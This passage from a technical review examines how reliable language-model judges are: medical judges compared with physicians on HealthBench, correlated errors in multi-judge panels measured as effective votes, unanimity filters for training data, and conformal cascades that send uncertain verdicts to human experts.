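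In a separate test, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma choose the better of two answers to patient cases invented by clinicians, using only the 576 pairs on which all the clinicians had given the same verdict. When Gemma and the clinicians both picked a winner, they disagreed 14% of the time. Most of these pairs had only two clinicians, so chance plays a part in their agreement here too, but the result is some evidence that Gemma errs on clearer cases as well as close calls.

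### Why the physicians disagree

Dropping the labels of a few eccentric physicians would do little to reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They estimated that the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion for 15.8%, while the other 81.8% depended on the particular case.

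Disputed items are also hard to identify in advance. A model that used features such as answer length and the criterion's wording had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that used a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than chance. Choosing uncertain items for expert labeling from the text alone is therefore unlikely to work well.

The best lead was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

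| Uncertainty in the prompt | Items | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, physicians disagreed no more often where medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts. The conclusion is right, but the 3% makes better prompts look less useful than they might be, because it measures how well the tags predict which items will be disputed, not how far the disagreement rate could fall. If filling the gaps in prompts lowered the disagreement rate on those items from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate across all these items would fall from 19% to 13%, almost a third. That is a best case, since vague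 prompts may also be harder in other ways.

A developer can rewrite a benchmark's prompts, but real users will still leave out information, and a medical model has to learn how to respond when they do. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the physicians disagreed most often on the one that covers this skill, seeking more context, where the disagreement rate was 30%.

More precise grading criteria may improve agreement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians break each expected answer into separate claims and link every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. When three other physicians marked a model's interpretations of laboratory reports, their average macro F1 was 0.904. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930. Part of the improvement over HealthBench comes from combining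 the views of several physicians in the reference labels. The physicians' score fell to 0.80 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

### From scoring answers to supervising training

HealthBench's score could serve as a reward with little change. RUBRIC-ARROW, described earlier, already trains models on almost the same kind of score. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used HealthBench only for testing, but they name reinforcement learning as a next step and cite two 2026 papers as evidence that it makes medical models safer and more helpful. A judge that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other may still not be fit to supervise such training.

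The first trouble with this is that the physicians' labels cover only the 34 consensus criteria, while the full benchmark also uses criteria written for a single conversation. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show how much the difference matters. They had two open models judge answers by gpt-oss-120b and compared the scores with those that OpenAI had published for the same model:

| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
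|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the case-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus criteria. OpenAI's scores come from its own run of the model, so GPT-4.1 and Gemma judged different answers. But Gemma and Qwen judged identical answers, and their scores still differed by 6 to 16 points.

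No single constant can correct for this. Subtracting 6.9 points from Gemma's scores would make them match GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark, but would leave the hard subset score 4.7 points too high and the consensus score 13.3 points too low. The right correction depends on the mix of criteria, which changes from one conversation to the next.

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a constant added to every score would cancel out. But a judge may be better at telling good answers from bad on one type of criterion than on another. Suppose its Youden's J is 0.5 on case-specific criteria and 0.8 on consensus criteria. Answer A deserves 3 points more than answer B on the case-specific criteria and 2 points fewer on the consensus ones, so A should win by 1 point. On average, the judge multiplies real differences by J, so it gives A a lead of 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.1 points, and training will tend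 to favour B. In effect, the judge has changed the physicians' weights. To detect this, a developer needs J for each type of criterion, but it can be calculated from HealthBench's labels for only one.

Macro F1 also can't reveal a faulty rubric, because a judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward bad advice if the criteria are wrong. While adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that took away 8 points for telling a user what to do while waiting for the emergency services, including following the dispatcher's instructions. Another rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient split or skip doses of an antidepressant, and took away 10 for recommending the same thing without advising the patient to consult the psychiatrist.

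A good HealthBench score also doesn't guarantee that a judge can filter training data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma and a second judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to screen samples of their training data. The judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Ten errors are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but missing six is a poor result for a filter meant to keep false medical claims out of a model.

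### Rules for accepting a judge

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a medical judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with physicians about completeness may not agree with them about safety. It cites a comparison of five judges by Williams and colleagues, in which even the best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Agreement also varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight judges on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On a set of published case conferences, the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with physicians 87% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time. No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks.

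The MeditronFO results show why safety needs its own check. When Gemma judged which of two answers was safer, its kappa with the clinicians was 0.20 across all the individual reviews and 0.31 on the pairs where the clinicians were unanimous about safety. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that 0.31 is about the same as the clinicians' kappa with each other, but 0.20 is the fairer figure to compare with it.

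Hisada and colleagues fixed their selection rule before comparing nine candidate judges. Two physicians judged each of 997 items, and a panel that included physicians settled their disagreements. The rule ranked judges by macro F1 against the resulting labels. The two physicians' agreement with each other, 0.756, served as a reference. A judge counted as equal to the best if the 95% interval for the difference between them stayed above −0.03. Among equal judges, the team preferred a model it could run itself, then the cheapest. The rule excluded any judge that gave more than 1% unreadable verdicts or matched its own earlier verdicts less than 90% of the time.

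All nine judges beat the reference line of 0.756, with scores from 0.795 to 0.851. Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode turned off scored highest. But the line was too low, because it compares one physician with another, whereas the judges were scored against cleaner labels settled by a panel. Against those same labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both better than the best judge. Those scores favor the physicians, because the panel started from their verdicts, so a fair line lies somewhere between 0.756 and their scores. For 52 of the conversations, Hisada and colleagues could also use HealthBench's original labels. Against these, judges working in English scored about 0.67, below the physicians' 0.728.

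The results also show why a rule should take into account the direction of a judge's errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its low reasoning setting, had almost the same macro F1 as the winner (0.846), but it scored whole answers 0.14 too low on average, compared with 0.05 for Qwen. If used as a filter with a fixed cutoff, it would reject more good answers.

Zhao and colleagues set a looser test. They would accept a judge if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. Their judge passed comfortably, scoring 0.930, which was above that average. But the second condition is weak, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass. The judge did worse than the physicians on only one of six stages, spotting critical safety errors, where it scored 0.906 against their 0.930. Its interval there ran from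 0.825 to 0.970, so it would pass on that stage alone even if its true score were well below theirs. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a minimum chosen beforehand would be safer, because a developer with too few labels would have to collect more.

Another option is to train the judge on physicians' labels. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 labelled verdicts. They still chose GPT-5.1 as the main judge for their Chinese medical benchmark, partly because it had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels and partly because it was stricter. A strict judge suits a benchmark that aims not to overstate what models can do, but in training it can withhold reward from good answers.

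### A task on which judges fall short of experts

Medical judges come close to the human baseline, but model judges fall short of it in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where the task is to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels in which they reported "strong" confidence. It has 92 pairs, and the estimated human agreement is 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

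With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for that 60% is about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers but barely distinguishable from chance.

Discussing the pairs and dropping doubtful verdicts made the judge's shortfall easier to see. Without those steps, the researchers would probably have agreed with each other less often, and a judge at 60% might have seemed close to human performance. The labels record what researchers prefer, and nobody yet knows whether the preferred proposals lead to better research. But a developer who used Fable 5 to pick the "chosen" proposal in each pair would go against the experts' confident preference about four times in ten.

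## How much nine agreeing judges add to one

A developer who doubts a single judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024, hoping that different models would make different mistakes and a vote would cancel them out. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority becomes more reliable as voters join, and approaches certainty, if the voters are right more often than not and vote independently. On a two-way choice, nine independent judges that are each right 68% of the time would produce a correct majority 87% of the time.

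*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how close language models come to this. Its panel had nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their task was natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and neither entails nor contradicts "The man is famous".

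Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the three labels above, and the labels in AlphaNLI mark which of two explanations better fits a short story. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

### Effective votes

For every judge and item, Kohli recorded a 1 if the judge was wrong and a 0 if it was right. The correlation between two judges' records is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Across the 36 pairs of judges on MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.391. The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of the items. Two judges with that error rate would both be wrong on 11% of items if their errors were unrelated, but on 19% with a correlation of 0.391.

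Effective votes convert this correlation into a number of independent judges. Suppose each judge's error record has variance $v$. The average of $n$ independent records has variance $v/n$. If there are $k$ judges and every pair has correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\bar\phi\bigr)}{k}$$

Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective votes:

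$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Kish published the formula in 1965 for survey samples, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. It assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated. The correlations actually ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a method without that assumption gave 2.16. The result was 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI.

As the number of judges $k$ grows, effective votes approach $1/\bar\phi$, here 2.56, so a hundred judges like these would give few more effective votes than nine. Panels of five averaged 1.96. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the figure for nine judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

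### The Condorcet gap

Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges to measure how much accuracy is lost to shared errors, which effective votes don't show. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them and, within each group, measured how often each real judge gave each label for each true answer. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those rates, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times per item. The Condorcet gap is the difference between the simulated panel's accuracy and the real panel's. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

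| Dataset | Simulated independent panel | Real panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The gap on MNLI is 22.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.5 to 24.1. The simulated judges also do worse on items that divide people, so human disagreement explains little of the gap. Sorting the items into ten groups instead of three explained at most about a third of the gap on any dataset. The method also counts errors as shared when an item is hard for models but easy for people. This is right for a developer, because the vote fails regardless of why the judges err together.

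A more serious objection is that some of the "errors" may be defensible, but ambiguity can't explain most of the result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed, it was worth 1.99.

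Kohli also estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority vote counts as the correct answer and so can never be wrong.

### Weighting the votes

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, assuming that judges err independently. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items scored 72.2%. A method that also accounted for the correlations was unstable. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell 2.5 points below the simple majority on AlphaNLI. The other two methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset.

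Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong, since giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Accuracy weights achieve little because they barely differ. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ran from 64% to 72%, so the weakest judge still had nearly as much weight as the strongest. Finding the best judge takes human labels, but so does accuracy weighting, and running one judge costs far less than running nine. When Kohli removed one judge at a time on MNLI, the majority vote improved in six of the nine cases.

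### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a panel that checked synthetic product data at Amazon. Each item pairs a product description with a claim about one attribute, and the label is "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". If the text describes a laptop stand with a silver finish and gives no weight, the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and any claim about its weight is unknown. The panel used seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, for a total of 21 judge configurations. Running all of them on 12,726 products cost $290.50.

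The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 effective votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)), only slightly more than Kohli's nine judges were worth. Yet the majority vote was right on about 95% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

The panel's true lead is probably smaller. An expert labelled only the 1,416 products on which the panel's majority disagreed with the label from the pipeline that generated the data. For the other 88.9%, the reference label is the one the panel and pipeline agreed on, so the panel automatically counts as right. An audit of 400 of these products suggests that about 2.4% of the agreed labels are wrong, or 2.1% of the whole dataset. Counting these as errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%.

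The best configuration's score would change too, though nobody has measured by how much. It should lose credit where it gave the same wrong label as the majority and gain credit where it gave the right one. It probably gave the wrong label at least as often as the right one, since most of the panel did, and in that case the panel's true lead is between 1 and 3 points.

It may seem odd that 2.6 effective votes helped here when 2.2 to 2.5 didn't help in Kohli's tests. The reason is that effective votes depend on the average correlation, while a majority vote fails only where more than half the judges are wrong. Imagine two panels of nine judges marking 200 items, with every judge wrong on 24 of them:

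| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Four judges wrong on each of 54 items, in changing combinations | All nine wrong on 9 items; one judge wrong on each of another 135 |
| Items on which an average pair is wrong together | 9 | 9 |
| Effective votes | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Majority verdicts wrong | 0 | 9 |

In Panel X, voting removes every error, and the judges disagree on every item that any of them gets wrong. In Panel Y, the errors that remain after voting are those on which all the judges agreed. Product descriptions mostly give a clear answer, so more of the errors in SynthAVE may have been slips by a minority of the judges, but on MNLI the majority was wrong 28% of the time.

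### What another model family adds

Scarinci and colleagues found that a panel of three model families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while a panel of one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%. The panels differed because errors were more correlated between prompts to the same model (0.53) than between families (0.34). Three prompts therefore provide about 1.5 effective votes, and three families provide about 1.8.

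Extra prompts still help a large panel. A panel of seven families scored 93.2% with one prompt per family and 95.2% with all three. Three families with all three prompts averaged 93.7%. Scarinci and colleagues advise developers to cut prompts before families, but for the full panel their figures don't clearly support this. Cutting to one prompt leaves seven judges and lowers the score by 2.0 points, while cutting to three families leaves nine judges and lowers it by 1.5.

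In Kohli's panel, choosing judges from different companies made less difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 from an average seven-judge panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

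The two studies are compatible, because Scarinci and colleagues' same-family judges were one model with different prompts, while Kohli's were different models. Changing the model helps more than changing the prompt, and also changing the company adds only a little. Judges from different companies still have a correlation of 0.34 to 0.39, which limits a panel of any size to fewer than three effective votes. It is more useful for a developer to measure the correlations than to count the companies, and Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled items.

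### Requiring every judge to agree

A stricter data filter keeps only the items that every judge on a panel accepts. The judge in the running example accepts 90% of good items and 30% of bad ones. Three independent judges with those rates would all accept 73% of the good items but only 2.7% of the bad ones. If 60% of the data were good, the share of bad items among those kept would fall from 18% with one judge to 2.4% with three. The real benefit is smaller because judges share some of their errors.

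Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, used such a filter to make training data for RoBERTa-base, a small model that does natural language inference. A language model wrote new sentence pairs with intended labels, and the team kept the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong. Such a pool probably contains many bad labels, because a correct answer from RoBERTa looks like a failure when the label is wrong. Up to three judges then checked the labels, and the team kept a pair only if all of them agreed with its intended label.

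| Judges that had to agree | Examples kept | Accuracy on SNLI after training |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Two | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Three | 6,438 | 92.13% |

RoBERTa scored higher with three judges than with one, despite training on 60% fewer examples. But this comparison overstates the panel's benefit, because one judge did slightly worse than none. Training on the same kind of data without a judge gave 91.55%, only about 0.6 points below the three-judge result. Three much smaller judges reached 90.96%, also below the unfiltered result.

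These differences are small. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 items, so each figure has a margin of error of about half a point, and Kazoom and colleagues report only one figure per panel. Their description doesn't make entirely clear whether the judges also filtered the test items, but the 92.13% matches the result they report elsewhere for the ordinary test set.

*PADMÉ* gives a closer look at what a second judge adds. The pipeline instructs an AI agent to behave better in one conversation than in another, and keeps the pair only if two judges both pick the intended winner. Six people reviewed 150 pairs from before the filter, three people to a pair, and their majority vote decided whether the label was valid:

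| | Pairs left | Valid labels | Invalid labels | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| First judge | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| Both judges | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first judge, which removed 22 of the 40 invalid labels and 14 of the 110 valid ones. The second judge removed only two of the remaining 18 invalid labels, along with eight valid ones. Its Youden's J on the pairs the first judge passed was about 0.03, hardly better than rejecting pairs at random.

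Eighteen invalid labels are too few for a precise estimate. The human verdicts are also uncertain, because the three reviewers were unanimous on only half of the pairs. Both judges accepted 16 of the invalid labels, and they may have been right about some of them. Another reason to expect a weak check from the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, is that it had also written the instructions meant to make one conversation better than the other.

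The studies look more consistent when each panel has two comparisons beside it:

| Panel | Easier comparison | Harder comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, majority of 9 on MNLI | +4.5 points over the average judge | +0.2 over the best judge |
| Scarinci and colleagues, majority of 21 | +7 over the average judge | +3 over the best judge, before correction |
| Kazoom and colleagues, unanimity of 3 | +1.1 over one judge | +0.6 over no filter |
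| *PADMÉ*, unanimity of 2 | +11.3 over no filter | +0.4 over one judge |

A panel usually beats an average judge, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labels and can't tell which judge is best. For a developer who has labels, the right comparison is between the panel and the best single judge, and only SynthAVE's panel clearly beat that judge. Kohli makes a similar point about the panels of Verga and colleagues, which did well against the average judge.

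### Errors that no judge flags

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurement of what a panel misses. In the study, 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts labelled about 6,000 pieces of feedback and found 7.6% invalid because they gave wrong advice or mentioned code that wasn't there. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

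All 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback (a figure caption in the paper gives 29%), and only 2% was caught by all 14. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Keeping only the feedback that all 14 judges accepted would have discarded 42% of the valid feedback and lowered the invalid share only from 7.6% to about 3.6%.

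Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid worked better than a majority vote. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. This rule suits judges that accept too much, because their rejections are more informative than their acceptances. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and a lower threshold can't help with invalid feedback that no judge rejects.

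Their best estimates of each generator's share of valid feedback came from a method that uses a calibration set. It fits the earlier pass-rate equation to all 14 generators and all 14 judges at once, and uses human labels to determine the judges' error rates. With labels for five generators, its largest error on a sixth averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. Like the simpler correction, it assumes that a judge errs at the same rates on every generator, an assumption that was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology test.

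Shared errors often have a shared cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which a whole panel gave the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format. On the other four, the models had all failed for the same reason. On one chemistry problem, for instance, they all followed the convention of giving enthalpy per mole. Similarly, on about half of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, the judges reported a contradiction where most people did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the dataset.

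Unanimity is also weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight model answers to each of a large set of medical questions. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level questions, all eight answers agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that would give the same wrong answer is unlikely to reject it.

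Developers can test a consensus even when no judge disagrees. *Unanimously Wrong* asked models the questions from the three easier benchmarks again, this time showing them retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. This changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Just telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 agreed answers. So the evidence helps, but it left at least 73% of the wrong answers unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) studied verdicts on which at least 80% of a panel agreed. Its risk score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the alternatives did on all five benchmarks.

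Disagreement remains a useful warning, as Kohli's MNLI results show:

| | Items | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge disagreed | 681 | 251 | 36.9% |
| All nine agreed | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |

If people reviewed every item the judges disagreed on and always got it right, they would correct 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have to check 68% of the data. The other 29 errors would still go into the training set, because all nine judges agreed on those items. If the judges had made their errors independently, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

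Some of the human labels therefore have to go to items on which all the judges agree. Scarinci and colleagues spent 100 of their 400 audit labels on products where all 21 configurations agreed, and two annotators found nothing to correct. That is good evidence for a task with clear answers, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or some 140 of the 4,612 unanimous products. Finding no errors in 300 such products would lower that limit to 1%.

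## Sending uncertain verdicts to human experts

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers wanted to choose a judge that could reward AI research assistants for good citations. They first needed labels to test the candidates against, and a person decided every item on which judges disagreed.

Their test material is one long report on 25 topics, from black holes to beekeeping, with 624 claims that each cite a web page. The team planted errors in about 60% of the claims. A judge decides whether each cited page is relevant to the claim and whether it supports it. One planted error is the claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a calculus textbook. The book covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

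Six judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered both questions for every claim. They agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer checked those and settled the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 support. On these split decisions, individual judges matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support.

The instructions probably caused much of the disagreement. The judges split on relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, as in the Taylor example. The relevance prompt asked, among other things, whether the page provided supporting information, which the other question already covers. Rewriting that line might settle many of the 263 cases with less work than labelling them, but someone had to read the disputed cases to find the problem in the prompt.

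### How good a cheap judge can be

Leung and colleagues then scored eight judges against the finished labels. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 for "pass" verdicts, 0.908 compared with 0.866 for Claude Opus 4.6, and cost about a twenty-third as much. On support, Opus 4.6 scored highest (0.750), but the intervals of all eight judges overlapped. They conclude that a citation judge need not be the most expensive model. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the judges are equally good, and a direct comparison on the same 624 claims might have shown differences between some of them.

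Both leaders were on the six-judge panel that produced the labels, which gave them an advantage on the unanimous decisions. The split decisions are a fairer test. On those, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance (0.832), but Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 on support, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not on the panel, scored 0.780. The results therefore still support using cheap judges, at least for this one document.

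F1 hides the direction of a judge's errors, as the paper stresses. Its published rates imply these counts for two judges on the support question:

| | F1 | Supported claims rejected (of 115) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 | 12 |

If used as a reward signal, GPT-5.4-mini would often reward unsupported citations, and GPT-OSS-120B would fail to reward nearly half of the good ones. Leung and colleagues call rejecting good citations the dominant failure on support, but GPT-5.4-mini's dominant failure is accepting unsupported ones.

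### A threshold with a guarantee

Sending every split verdict to a person would have required human review of 30% of the decisions here, with no guarantee about the accuracy of the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers such a guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers. The method lets a judge abstain when its confidence is low.

The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The judge sees the same pair of answers five times, each time after five examples of a different person's choices, and predicts what that person would choose. If its probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.70, so the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 22 points to under 10. Examples with random labels reduced it to 11, so most of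 the gain came from varying the prompt rather than imitating people. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the labels on examples in a judge's prompt can inflate its verdicts. If all five sets of examples were skewed the same way, the simulated annotators would agree because of that skew rather than the quality of the answers.

The next step is to set the threshold, using a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human preferences. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. At each level it counts how often the accepted verdicts contradict the human majority, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate. Suppose a developer will tolerate 15% disagreement and a 10% risk that the chosen threshold breaks that limit. With one judge, two of the levels might look like this:

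| Threshold | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 42 | 14.0% | 16.9% |

The threshold of 0.90 passes, but 0.80 fails because its true rate could plausibly be above 15%, even though its observed rate is below that. The procedure stops at the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds 15%.

A pair below the threshold goes to a stronger judge. That judge has its own threshold, which the developer sets using only the calibration pairs that the earlier judge declined. With three judges, the developer allots each a third of the 10% risk. If no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict, and the developer can send it to a person.

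The guarantee has two parts. Write $\alpha$ for the tolerated disagreement and $\delta$ for the risk of a bad threshold. Then

$$P(\text{judge agrees with the human majority} \mid \text{judge gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of calibration set. In the example, a developer who repeated the whole procedure with fresh calibration sets would get at least 85% agreement at least 90% of the time.

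Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as successive judges. The cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 runs and gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs. GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. Judging every pair alone, it agreed with people 78% of the time. With its threshold set from the observed rate, without the upper limit, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only 54% of runs. All three models are long out of date, but the procedure works with any judge.

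For a training set, an 85% guarantee is fairly weak. Out of 10,000 pairs, the cascade would judge about 6,300, and up to 945 of those verdicts could be wrong. Even if experts labelled the other 3,700 perfectly, more than 9% of the dataset could have the wrong label. The guarantee is also an average, so the errors could be concentrated in one topic.

The number of abstentions depends on how well the confidence score picks out errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that a judge with error rate $\mu$ must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of items to meet a target error rate $\alpha$. For GPT-4-turbo, with a 22% error rate and a 15% target, that minimum is about 8%. GPT-4-turbo actually abstained on 39%, even without the safety margin. A better confidence score could save experts much of this work.

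### New data and looser guarantees

The guarantee assumes that new items are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some Chatbot Arena models and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs. Larger changes are more likely to make it miss the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* studied tasks such as question answering and data extraction, and found that a fixed threshold moved to another dataset missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

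Reinforcement learning itself changes the data, because the policy's answers change as it learns. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting new human preferences before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a newer model's answers. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) proposes monitoring the thresholds and recalibrating when they drift. Recalculating a threshold takes little compute, but it needs recent human labels.

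*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper, also changes the guarantee and uses a simpler rule, which allows at most $\alpha n - 1$ errors among $n$ accepted calibration items. In the table above, the threshold of 0.80 would now pass, because its 42 errors are below the limit of 0.15 × 300 − 1 = 44. The judge could then handle 300 pairs instead of 200.

*SCOPE*'s error limit, however, holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In a test on safety preferences with a 10% target, a small judge's error rate averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across random splits. Some of that variation comes from small test samples, but many individual splits must have exceeded the target. A developer with one calibration set and one expensive training run planned has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee. *SCOPE* also replaces independence with a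 slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the items carries no information. A change of generator would still violate this assumption.

*SCOPE* gets its confidence score by running the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60 and the judge probably abstains. For Qwen2.5-14B on the MT-Bench dataset, this score separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators. It takes two calls to the judge instead of five, but it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

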